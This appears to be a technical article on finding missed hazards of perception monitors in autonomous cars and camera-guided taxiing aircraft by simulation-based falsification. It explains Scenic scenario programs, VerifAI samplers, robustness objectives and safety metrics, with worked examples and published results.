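# Simulation-based falsification to find missed hazards of perception monitors

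## What it means for a perception monitor to miss a hazard

A perception monitor is a runtime check on a system that uses cameras or other sensors to perceive its surroundings. It raises an alarm when the perception component's output, or the conditions in which it is working, are unreliable. Simulation-based falsification tests such a monitor before the system goes into service. A program varies the weather, the light and the behaviour of other traffic in a simulated world, and searches for runs in which perception fails, the system becomes unsafe and no alarm comes in time. Researchers have applied it mainly to cars and to aircraft that use cameras to taxi.

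### The parts of the system

In a car with an emergency braking function, for example, the perception component, usually a deep neural network, turns each camera image into an estimate of the world, such as a box around every pedestrian. The controller uses that estimate to decide when to brake. The monitor watches the perception component's inputs, internal values or outputs. If the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, which is either a simpler controller that does not rely on the network, a stopping manoeuvre, or a human driver.

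The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why testing the network beforehand is not enough. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the network learns from examples. Its workings are opaque, and the space of possible images is too large to test completely. The network can also be wrong with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor warning of errors.

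The fallback also has weaknesses. Handing control to a human is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, and an emergency stop may not be safe on a motorway. A car could avoid hitting anyone by always braking, but it would never reach its destination. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which covers the design of safe controllers around unreliable perception, rules out that solution from the start.

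### Kinds of monitor

Many monitors compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. A common method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training images. A new image with a high reconstruction error is probably unlike the training data, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

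Uncertainty estimates are derived from the perception network. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network several times on the same image, with different randomly chosen units switched off each time, and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues judge that current approximations are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems, though they expect this may change.

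Consistency checks compare the network's output with data from a laser scanner or second camera covering the same scene, or compare successive frames, since a pedestrian should not vanish and reappear. Second sensors help most when the task is geometric. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that something stands at the roadside, but it can't determine what the sign on it means.

A monitor can also ignore the images and check whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is meant to operate safely, such as types of road, weather, times of day and speeds. For a system that detects runways during landing, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor that compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a permitted approach cone, for instance an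 along-track distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead learn the rules from data. Their monitor groups past images by weather, scene, time of day and contrast, and records which groups the detector tends to get wrong.

The ODD and the training data can differ. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in their training set fell inside the approach cone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, whereas a rare European sign lies inside it even if the training set holds hardly any examples. A check of operating conditions would not flag the rare sign, though an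 OOD score might. Neither is designed to detect the network's mistakes on familiar-looking images.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) addresses that last case with a monitor trained on images labelled by whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed any person in them. The monitor maps the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, into a shared space and raises an alarm when the angle between them is large. On ordinary photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

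Three OOD methods did little better than chance on the same photographs. Given one safe and one unsafe image, they ranked the unsafe one as more suspect 52 to 54% of the time, compared with 93% for the new monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the new monitor, which was trained on failure labels that the OOD methods did not have. The gain was also much smaller in images of rain, snow and fog, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

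All these figures count people in photographs. They leave open whether a car would have hit any of the people whom the detector missed.

### From a wrong image to a missed hazard

Many perception errors have no consequences. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp will drive the same way. An undetected pedestrian on the pavement matters less than one in the lane. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and others on an obstacle detector for cars, whose errors threatened safety only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles. Duration also matters, because a car may drive safely through an error that lasts a single frame but crash if the same error lasts two seconds.

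The definition of a missed hazard must therefore refer to the whole system. A hazard is a run, or part of one, in which a perception error leads the system to violate its safety requirement, such as "never touch a pedestrian". The monitor misses a hazard if it raises no alarm early enough for the fallback to prevent the violation. Let $t_a$ be the time of the first alarm, or infinity if there is none, and let $t^*$ be the last moment at which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The monitor misses the hazard if $t_a > t^*$.

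Whether a monitor misses a hazard depends on the fallback that its alarm triggers. Suppose that a car travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian in the lane whom the detector has missed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 metres to stop. If the fallback is an automatic brake that acts at once, $t^*$ is the moment at which the car is 14 metres away. An alarm at 10 metres is too late, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. If the fallback is a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 21 metres before braking, so the alarm has to come at 35 metres. An alarm at 20 metres is therefore early enough for the automatic brake but too late for the human driver.

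Late alarms also occur on the road. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The software is supposed to detect when fog, glare or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that this function failed in nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. These findings were preliminary, as the investigation was still open.

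Four outcomes are possible once the definition covers the whole run:

| Outcome | Without an alarm, the run would | Alarm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught hazard | violate the requirement | in time | Fog hides a pedestrian from the detector. A contrast check raises an alarm at 40 metres and the car stops. |
| Missed hazard | violate the requirement | none, or too late | The detector loses a pedestrian against a low sun. The first alarm comes at 10 metres. |
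| False alarm | stay safe | raised | Drops on the lens push up the OOD score on an empty road, and the car stops for nothing. |
| Quiet safe run | stay safe | none | The detector takes a tree for a street lamp. No alarm follows and the car drives on correctly. |

The quiet safe run in the table contains a perception error that the monitor did not report. A test that scores single images would count this as a monitor failure, but at the system level it is the correct result because the run was safe.

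### Measuring what a monitor adds

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that capture this. They give each run a safety return $R^S$, which falls when something dangerous happens, and a mission return $R^M$, which rises as the system gets on with its task. They then compare the perception component alone, $f$, the same component with its monitor, $(f,m)$, and a perfect perception component, $f^*$. Averaged over the operating conditions, the measures are:

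$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Safety gain} &= R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f \\
\text{Residual hazard} &= R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)} \\
\text{Availability cost} &= R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the danger that remains. They add up to all the danger that perception errors cause. Availability cost is the useful work lost to alarms.

In a simple example, 10 of 100 runs would end in a collision without the monitor. Each collision counts as a loss of 1 in safety, and each completed trip counts as 1 in mission return. If the monitor prevents 7 of the collisions, the safety gain is 0.07 and the residual hazard, which here is the share of runs with a missed hazard, is 0.03. If it also halts 18 of the 90 runs that would have finished safely, the availability cost is 0.18.

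Guerin and colleagues show how much the level of scoring matters with an experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of a car with an emergency brake. The monitor raises an alarm when image contrast drops too low or when boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran this one scenario 53 times, each time corrupting the images in a different way or to a different degree, with smoke, sun flare, rain or dead pixels for instance. They then scored the same monitor once by its detection of errors in single images and once by the accidents that it prevented:

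| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored image by image, the monitor looks good, catching about three-quarters of the errors and rarely interfering. Over whole runs, it prevented only 4 of the 8 accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The loss is so large because a single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run, whereas it affects only one image when images are scored separately. Guerin and colleagues assumed that the car halts from one frame to the next, so an alarm an instant before impact still counted as timely. With a real braking distance, the monitor would probably have prevented fewer accidents. The experiment used 53 variants of a single scene, so it is more useful for comparing the two ways of scoring than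 for judging how this monitor would perform on other roads.

False alarms can also reduce safety. In a second experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone has to pick an emergency landing zone in a city. If the monitor rejects a good zone, the drone may be left with a worse one, and the safety gain can then be negative.

Researchers do not always apply the three measures to whole runs. Dario and colleagues apply them to single runway images and call an image dangerous if the detector draws one wrong box or omits one. This is reasonable for comparing monitors for one detector, but a residual hazard of 0.05 measured this way does not mean a 5% chance of a missed hazard during landing.

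### Why the search takes place in simulation

Recorded data contain few missed hazards, because dangerous situations are rare in normal driving. Hodge and colleagues note that some of the relevant data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. The misses that do get recorded are hard to find, because a recording does not include the true position of every pedestrian and somebody has to label it afterwards. If a fleet saves only the frames on which its monitor raised an alarm, it will keep the caught hazards and the false alarms but not the misses. Jalopnik reports that NHTSA's investigators believed limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

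A recording also shows only what happened after the actions the system actually took, and more data would not change this. If the monitor had raised its alarm two seconds earlier, the car would have slowed and the camera would have captured images that are not in the recording. Finding out what would have happened requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison by Haq and others in which tests in simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on fixed data did not.

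A simulator runs the closed loop and also supplies the labels. It records the true positions of objects such as pedestrians at every step, so a program can check the safety requirement directly. It can also restart a run from the same initial conditions, which no road test allows. Rerunning the scene without the monitor shows whether an alarm was false. Rerunning it with the fallback engaged at earlier and earlier moments shows when the violation first disappears, which gives $t^*$. However, the labels hold for the simulated world, and the reality gap, the difference between what happens there and in the corresponding real situation, limits how well they apply outside it.

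Simulating scenes at random would waste most of the effort on safe runs. Falsification instead searches for inputs or conditions under which a system violates a stated requirement. A simulated run that violates the requirement is called a counterexample. Tools for this search include Scenic, a language for describing ranges of scenes, and VerifAI, a toolkit for searching those ranges.

Many methods guide the search with a robustness value, which measures how far a run is from violating its requirement and is negative when the run violates it. If the requirement is to stay at least 1 metre from every pedestrian, the robustness value can be the smallest distance during the run minus 1. A closest approach of 4 metres gives 3, one of 1.2 metres gives 0.2, and one of 0.6 metres gives −0.4. The first two runs both pass, but the second came much closer to failing, so it makes sense to try similar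 conditions next.

For missed hazards the requirement has two parts: the car keeps its distance, or the alarm comes by $t^*$. Let the system run with the alarm recorded but not acted upon, and write $\rho_{\text{safe}}$ for the distance margin just described. For a run that ends in a violation, a suitable value is

$$
\rho = \max\left(\rho_{\text{safe}},\; c\,(t^* - t_a)\right),
$$

where the positive constant $c$ puts seconds and metres on a comparable scale. For a run that stays safe there is no deadline for the alarm, and $\rho$ is simply $\rho_{\text{safe}}$. The value is negative only when the car came too close and the alarm was late or absent. A search that minimises $\rho_{\text{safe}}$ alone finds crashes, including those that the monitor would have prevented. Minimising $\rho$ directs it to the crashes that the monitor missed.

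## Scenic and VerifAI: describing an environment as a program and searching it

A search for missed hazards needs a definition of what may vary between simulated runs. Varying everything at random works badly. In an example from *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a dozen cars are placed at random, so many would stand sideways or backwards on the road and some would overlap. The paper's language, also called Scenic, lets a tester write a scenario program that defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what happens in them. The program can be as narrow as one car at one exact spot or as broad as a car anywhere on a road. VerifAI, a toolkit built by largely the same researchers, picks scenes from such a program, runs them in a simulator and scores the results.

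### A runway as a program

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, print a 16-line Scenic program for an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers it back. The images come from a flight simulator, X-Plane. The first statement sets the time of day:

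```
param zulu_time = (Range(6, 18) + 8) * 60 * 60
```

`Range(6, 18)` draws a number between 6 and 18, with all values equally likely, so the local time is between 6 am and 6 pm. Adding 8 converts it to Greenwich Mean Time, which X-Plane uses, and the multiplications convert hours to seconds, so noon becomes 72,000. The word `param` marks a setting of the whole simulation rather than a property of one object.

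Clouds and rain depend on each other, so the program draws them as a pair from two alternatives:

```
(Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), 0): 2
(Uniform(3, 4, 5), Range(0.25, 1)): 1
```

The numbers after the colons are weights. The dry alternative is twice as likely as the wet one, so it rains in a third of the scenes. A dry scene can have any of six cloud types, while a wet scene has type 3, 4 or 5 and a rain intensity between 25% and 100%. Cloud types 3 to 5 therefore each appear in 2/9 of all scenes, and types 0 to 2 each appear in 1/9. Two statements then pass the cloud type and the rain to the simulator.

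The last statement places the aircraft:

```
ego = Plane at Range(-8, 8) @ Range(0, 2000),
      facing Range(-30, 30) deg
```

`ego` is the object under test, and its camera supplies the images. The `@` sign combines two numbers into a position, here up to 8 metres left or right of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres along the runway. The aircraft can point up to 30 degrees to either side.

Six numbers, called semantic features, now describe a scene completely: time, cloud type, rain, two coordinates and a heading. They are much easier to search than the thousands of pixels in an image, and an engineer can read a counterexample directly, such as "9 am, overcast, 5 metres left of centre".

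The program also limits what the search can find. It never generates night scenes or rain lighter than 25%, so the search cannot reveal that a monitor misses hazards only in drizzle. It also has no parameter for skid marks, although Torfah and colleagues list them among the conditions that may affect the network. The marks in view change only because the aircraft starts at different places along the runway.

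### Constraints and behaviour over time

By default, Scenic requires every object in a scene to lie inside the workspace, to be visible from `ego`, and not to intersect any other object. A tester can add conditions with `require`. Scenic then uses rejection sampling. It draws values for all the random quantities, checks the conditions, and discards the draw if any of them fails. The remaining scenes follow the original distribution, restricted to scenes that meet the conditions.

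If a condition holds in only one draw out of 50, Scenic needs 50 draws on average to produce one scene. It avoids some of these draws by first excluding regions where the condition can't hold. For example, if a car must be within 5 metres of a taxi, Scenic can skip positions more than 5 metres from anywhere a taxi could be. A tester can also limit the number of draws. The example configuration in *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the manual for the Scenic-based driving benchmark ScenicRules, allows 2,000.

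A program can also require a condition to hold with only a minimum probability. For example, `require[0.5] carB can see ego` means that the second car must see the first with a probability of at least 0.5. The `mutate` statement adds random noise to an object's position and heading. After a search has found a missed hazard, using `mutate` to vary the scene shows whether the monitor fails only at that point or across a whole region.

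Objects can also act during the run. A behaviour is a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions, such as a throttle setting, at each time step. Fremont and colleagues give this one:

```
behavior WaitUntilClose(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

A car with this behaviour stands still until the car under test is within 15 metres, then pulls out and follows its lane. A tester could give a pedestrian a similar behaviour and let the search vary the trigger distance, which determines how much time the detector and its monitor have to respond.

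Interrupts combine simple behaviours into complicated ones. A car can follow its lane, overtake when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and switch to collision avoidance when the time to collision drops below 5 seconds. Interrupts listed later in the program take priority over earlier ones, and when an interrupt ends, the car resumes its previous behaviour.

Scenic draws random values inside a behaviour while the simulation is running, so two runs from the same initial scene can differ. In the reruns that establish the alarm deadline $t^*$, the pedestrian may step out at a different moment each time unless the tester also fixes the random seed.

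Conditions can also cover the whole run. A `require always` condition must hold at every step, and a `require eventually` condition must hold at at least one step. If either fails, Scenic rejects the entire simulation, which wastes much more computation than rejecting a scene before the simulator starts.

### What Scenic 3.0 added

Early versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and objects as boxes. They also ignored occlusion, so a car behind a building could count as visible. In a perception test, this produces wrong labels, and the detector appears to have missed a car that no camera could have seen.

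Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) added three-dimensional geometry and exact shapes to the language in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*. Scenic now traces rays between two objects to check whether anything blocks one's view of the other. Version 3.0 also accepts any condition in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. In the previous version, a condition such as "cars A and B enter the intersection after car C" took eight lines of hand-written code.

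The two additions come together in a scenario where the car under test has to yield to another car, which approaches from a side road behind buildings. One line restricts the simulations to the hard cases:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

The crossing car now stays hidden until it is less than 75 metres away. Vin and colleagues generated images of these scenes to train and test perception systems. The scenes would also suit a search for late alarms, because the car comes into view shortly before the deadline for braking.

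In a second case study, Vin and colleagues tested a robot vacuum that had to clean at least a third of a furnished room within five minutes. They scattered 0 to 16 toys on the floor and ran 25 simulations for each of six toy counts. The average robustness value fell as the number of toys increased, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 44% of the runs. These runs used no search algorithm. Sampling from the program is enough to find failures this common.

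### VerifAI's loop

Rare failures need a search. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, describe a toolkit that takes three inputs: the system under test, a description of its environment, usually in Scenic, and a requirement. It then repeats four steps:

1. The sampler picks a value for each semantic feature.
2. The simulator builds the scene, runs the system in closed loop and returns a record of the run.
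3. An evaluator computes the robustness value from the record.
4. VerifAI stores the result, and some samplers use it to choose the next point.

Dreossi and colleagues call the evaluator in step 3 a monitor. Unlike a perception monitor, it has access to the true position of every object and exists only in the test.

A few fixed rules convert the requirement into a formula for the robustness value. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives these rules for signal temporal logic, a notation that also covers times and measured quantities. "Always" becomes the minimum over time, and "eventually" the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "not" reverses the sign, so "or" takes the larger. The vacuum cleaner's requirement uses "eventually", so its robustness value is the largest share of floor cleaned within the five minutes, minus one third. If the robot cleans 28%,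 the value is about −0.05.

Dreossi and colleagues tried the loop on a simulated car that has to drive around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate drops below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the broken-down vehicle was orange. The network did not detect the orange cones in front of that vehicle, the lane change began too late, and the car crashed.

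Nobody had to suspect orange vehicles beforehand, but somebody had to include colour among the features.

VerifAI stores counterexamples in an error table, with one row for each run and one column for each feature. For ordered features, such as distance, it can apply principal component analysis to find the directions in which the failures vary most. For unordered features, such as colour, it lists the most frequent values. If the colour is orange in every row, for example, it is a likely cause of the failures.

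The same loop can measure how early a warning has to come. In 2017, a human driver turning left in Tempe, Arizona, hit an autonomous car that was going straight, after two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a Scenic program for the crash and varied the starting positions. In some runs, a simulated "smart intersection" warned the autonomous car, which then braked. Such runs show how much notice the car needs to avoid the crash reliably. A perception monitor must also raise its alarm early enough for the car to respond.

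### Choosing the next point

Samplers differ in how they use past results. Passive samplers ignore them. Active samplers use them to move towards failures.

Uniform random sampling is the simplest passive method. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) judges it effective but warns that it may cover the space poorly, since random points leave gaps and clusters. The paper also describes the usual remedy, a low-discrepancy sequence, and *Automatic Synthesis of Experiment Designs from Probabilistic Environment Specifications* (2021) confirms that such sequences tend to spread points more evenly than random draws. VerifAI offers the Halton sequence, which assigns a different prime number to each feature. With the prime 2, the sequence starts 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and each new point lands in a gap between earlier ones. Applied to the runway's time of day, this gives noon, 9 am, 3 pm,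 7.30 am and 1.30 pm. With the prime 3, it starts 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, which puts the aircraft 2.7 metres left of the centreline, 2.7 metres right, 6.2 metres left and 0.9 metres left. Halton sampling is a good first pass when nobody yet knows where the failures are, though it becomes less even when there are many features.

VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler is an active sampler that divides the range of each feature into equal buckets and starts with a given probability for each. When runs in a bucket violate the requirement, the sampler raises that bucket's probability. With five buckets for time of day, failures around sunrise would shift more and more runs into the first bucket, from 6.00 to 8.24 am. The sampler finds many counterexamples quickly, but they tend to be similar, and it might stop exploring a second cluster of failures in the late afternoon.

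The bandit sampler is meant to correct this. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide his coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, treat each bucket as a machine and choose the bucket $j$ with the highest value of

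$$
Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}},
$$

where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of runs in the bucket that gave a counterexample, $T_j$ is the number of runs in it so far, and $t$ is the number of runs overall. The second term is a bonus for neglected buckets. Suppose that after 100 runs one bucket has given 20 counterexamples in 40 runs and another has given none in 5. The first scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the second. After five more fruitless runs there, the second bucket's score has dropped to 0.97 and the sampler returns to the first.

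Both bucket methods treat the features one at a time. Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway if it starts left of centre and points left, or starts right of centre and points right. Half the runs from each side fail, as do half the runs with each heading. The counts for single features are therefore equal, and neither sampler can learn which combinations are dangerous. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest analysing correlations between features as future work.

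Bayesian optimisation can capture such combinations. It fits a statistical model to the robustness values measured so far, predicts a value and an uncertainty for each untested point, and simulates the most promising one. It works best for slow simulations with few features, because fitting the model takes time and gets harder with each added feature.

### More simulators and more objectives

A single simulation can take a minute or more, which limits every sampler, so Viswanadha and colleagues ran five simulators in parallel. They tested seven driving scenarios, based on the US road safety regulator's list of typical pre-crash situations, for 30 minutes each in the CARLA simulator. A run counted as a counterexample if the test car's centre came within 5 metres of another vehicle's centre. The parallel version completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many runs as the serial one. The bandit sampler found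 more counterexamples than Halton sampling. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but they were more varied.

With more runs, Viswanadha and colleagues also estimated the probability of an unsafe run more precisely. The 95% confidence intervals shrank to 44–61% of their former width. They calculated the intervals from Halton points using a formula that assumes independent random draws, so the intervals are approximate.

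The second extension handles several requirements at once. A rulebook ranks the requirements, for example by putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, though it may leave some pairs unranked. The sampler keeps every combination of violated requirements that no other combination outranks, and counts how often each bucket led to it. This lets it build up from a run that violates two requirements to one that violates three.

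To test this, they sent the car into a four-way intersection with five other vehicles and set five requirements, one for the distance to each vehicle:

| Treatment of the five requirements | One simulator | Five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked in a rulebook | 4 violated | 5 violated |
| Separate but unranked | 3 violated | 4 violated |
| Merged into one that fails only if all five fail | none found | none found |

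Viswanadha and colleagues report the merged result without separating the serial and parallel cases. They also used cross-entropy for the merged requirement and the bandit sampler for the others, so part of the difference may come from the sampler. Merging still has an obvious drawback, because the merged value is the largest of the five distances. A run that violates four requirements therefore scores no better than one that violates none, if the fifth distance is the same.

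ScenicRules, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, extends the idea to 19 driving rules, from collisions down to passenger comfort. It gives each run an error value, which is the sum of the weights of all violated rules. A rule's weight is $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules that rank below it. In the paper's example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a run that violates the first rule and one of the last two has an error value of 9. The top rule outweighs the other three together, so a collision always counts for more than any set of lesser faults.

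They combined these rules with 200 Scenic programs for common traffic situations and 27 for near-accidents. A language model wrote the near-accident programs from collision reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, and its code usually needed only small corrections by hand. They tested two driving agents, one that follows a set path and one trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 bandit samples per program. At about 20 seconds each, the 6,810 runs for one agent would take about 38 hours on a single simulator.

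Between 76.6% and 99.3% of the runs violated at least one rule, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. These rates are less serious than they seem, because drifting from the middle of the lane counts as a violation. The average error value, scaled so that 1 means a run broke every rule, was at most 0.16 in the common scenarios but reached 0.47 for the path-following agent in near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists.

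The same program could produce quite different failures. At an intersection with an oncoming car turning left, the agent failed to yield and crashed in one run, and swerved out of the drivable area in another. ScenicRules tests driving decisions and doesn't involve a perception monitor. However, each rule is a Python function that scores the record of a run, so a tester could add a rule that scores a monitor's alarms.

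### An objective for missed hazards

The objective in the previous section used the time of the first alarm, which is infinite if the monitor never raises one. The search then cannot distinguish a monitor that almost reacted from one that did not react at all.

The score that most monitors compare with a threshold contains this information. As an illustration, again with the alarms recorded but not acted upon, let $r$ be the safety robustness of the run, $s(t)$ the monitor's score at time $t$, and $\theta$ the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Then define

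$$
a = \max_{t \le t^*} s(t) - \theta, \qquad g = \max(r, a).
$$

The alarm comes in time exactly when $a \ge 0$. The larger of two values is negative only if both are, so $g$ is negative exactly when the run is unsafe and no alarm came by the deadline. Safe runs have no deadline, so the maximum is taken over the whole run. A safe run still cannot count as a miss, because its $r$ is not negative.

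Take again the requirement to stay at least 1 metre from every pedestrian, and a monitor with an out-of-distribution score and a threshold of 0.60:

| Run | Closest approach | $r$ | Highest score in time | $a$ | $g$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.4 | safe |
| 2 | 0.1 m | −0.9 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.12 | caught hazard |
| 3 | 0.5 m | −0.5 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.19 | missed hazard |

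Run 2 has the lowest $r$, but run 3 has the lowest $g$. Run 2 is still useful because its score was only 0.12 above the threshold of 0.60. Slightly thinner fog might bring the score below the threshold while the detector still fails.

VerifAI accepts a function like $g$ as its requirement, but the tester still has to find the deadline $t^*$ by rerunning each unsafe run. A 10-second approach with steps of 0.1 seconds has 100 candidates, and repeatedly halving the interval finds the deadline in about seven reruns, provided that engaging the fallback earlier never makes the outcome worse. A fixed allowance takes less computation. Torfah and colleagues use one to label training data for monitors, looking ahead by a set number of steps based on the time that the contingency plan needs. One more rerun, with the true positions in place of the network's output, shows whether perception caused the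 violation. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the run is not a hazard in the sense used here.

The two terms have different units, metres for $r$ and score units for $a$. Multiplying either by a positive constant cannot change the sign of $g$, so it does not affect which runs count as misses, but it does affect the search because it can change which runs appear closest to a miss. In the table, run 2 is closer to a miss than run 1. If $r$ were in units of 10 metres, run 1 would have a value of 0.04 and appear closer than run 2 at 0.12. A reasonable approach is to simulate a few hundred random scenes first and divide each term by its typical spread.

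A yes/no alarm causes more trouble because it gives the search no slope to follow. If $a$ is 1 when the alarm comes in time and −1 when it does not, every caught hazard has $g = 1$, whether the score was 0.61 or 0.95. A small change to the scene then leaves $g$ the same until the alarm disappears. Chang and colleagues met a similar problem with their rule about staying in the drivable area. They first measured how much of the car lay outside the area, but this figure stops growing once the whole car is out, so they had to add a term for the distance.

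Rule-based monitors can often provide a graded value too. A monitor that permits a roll of up to 10 degrees can output how many degrees remain before it raises an alarm. If a monitor raises an alarm only after five high scores in a row, $a$ should take the lowest score in each run of five consecutive scores, then return the highest of these minimums.

The slope helps Bayesian optimisation and other methods that use the value of $g$. The bandit sampler only counts counterexamples, so the slope doesn't help it unless the tester also counts near misses as counterexamples, say every run with $g$ below 0.1.

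Like the merged requirement at the intersection, $g$ hides one of its terms. While a run is safe and the monitor is quiet, $g$ depends only on $r$, so a falling monitor score does not affect it. The alternative is to keep $r$ and $a$ as separate objectives in a rulebook, with safety ranked first. The sampler could then collect crashes, including those the monitor caught, and search from them towards crashes it missed. Nobody has yet shown on a perception monitor which version works better.

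A tester can also let the alarms trigger the fallback and search only for safety violations. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021), a set of tutorial slides on both tools, recommends such tests with the monitor in the loop. They need no deadline, and they expose fallbacks that fail even after a timely alarm. But a violation does not reveal whether the monitor or the fallback was at fault, and the switch to the fallback makes the objective discontinuous. It seems sensible to search with $g$ and then confirm each miss with the monitor in the loop.

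### No search algorithm wins everywhere

A good objective still needs a suitable algorithm. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, compared four algorithms from two widely used falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo. All four try inputs, measure the robustness and move towards lower values, but they choose their steps differently. The systems under test included cruise control and engine fuel control, each with a traditional controller and with several learned ones. Every algorithm had 30 attempts per system, with up to 300 simulations in each. The table gives the number of successful attempts for four of the systems:

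| System and controller | Nelder-Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each algorithm failed completely on at least one system that another algorithm falsified. Song and colleagues say this proves the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no optimisation method is best for all problems. An experiment can only illustrate a theorem, but the best algorithm did depend on the system. In the fuel system, replacing only the controller reversed the ranking of the algorithms. Retraining a perception network or its monitor might do the same.

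The comparison is several years old, and it involved neither cameras nor VerifAI's samplers. Later work has added methods without settling on one. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) use recorded runs to train a substitute for the simulator that needs less compute, then search the substitute. If it is a neural network, they can use the many existing algorithms for attacking such networks. They rerun each suspected counterexample on the original system and exclude the spurious ones from further search. A decision tree takes less compute to train, and its branches show which ranges of input lead to violations. They report promising results with the trees on the 2024 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools.

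VerifAI offers a range of search algorithms through one interface because the algorithms have complementary strengths. A search for missed hazards can also combine several, for instance by starting with Halton points, then using a bandit sampler, and finally running Bayesian optimisation around the lowest values of $g$. If only one sampler has run and it found no misses, the monitor may still have misses that the sampler failed to find.

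## Aircraft taxiing: a learned monitor that missed the skid marks

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Boeing on the taxiing aircraft whose Scenic program appears in the previous section. In 2020 they searched for conditions that made its perception fail, and in 2021 they trained a monitor on simulated runs. The monitor raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the perception network. But it missed a second cause of failure, skid marks on the runway, because its inputs contained no information about them.

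### TaxiNet and X-Plane

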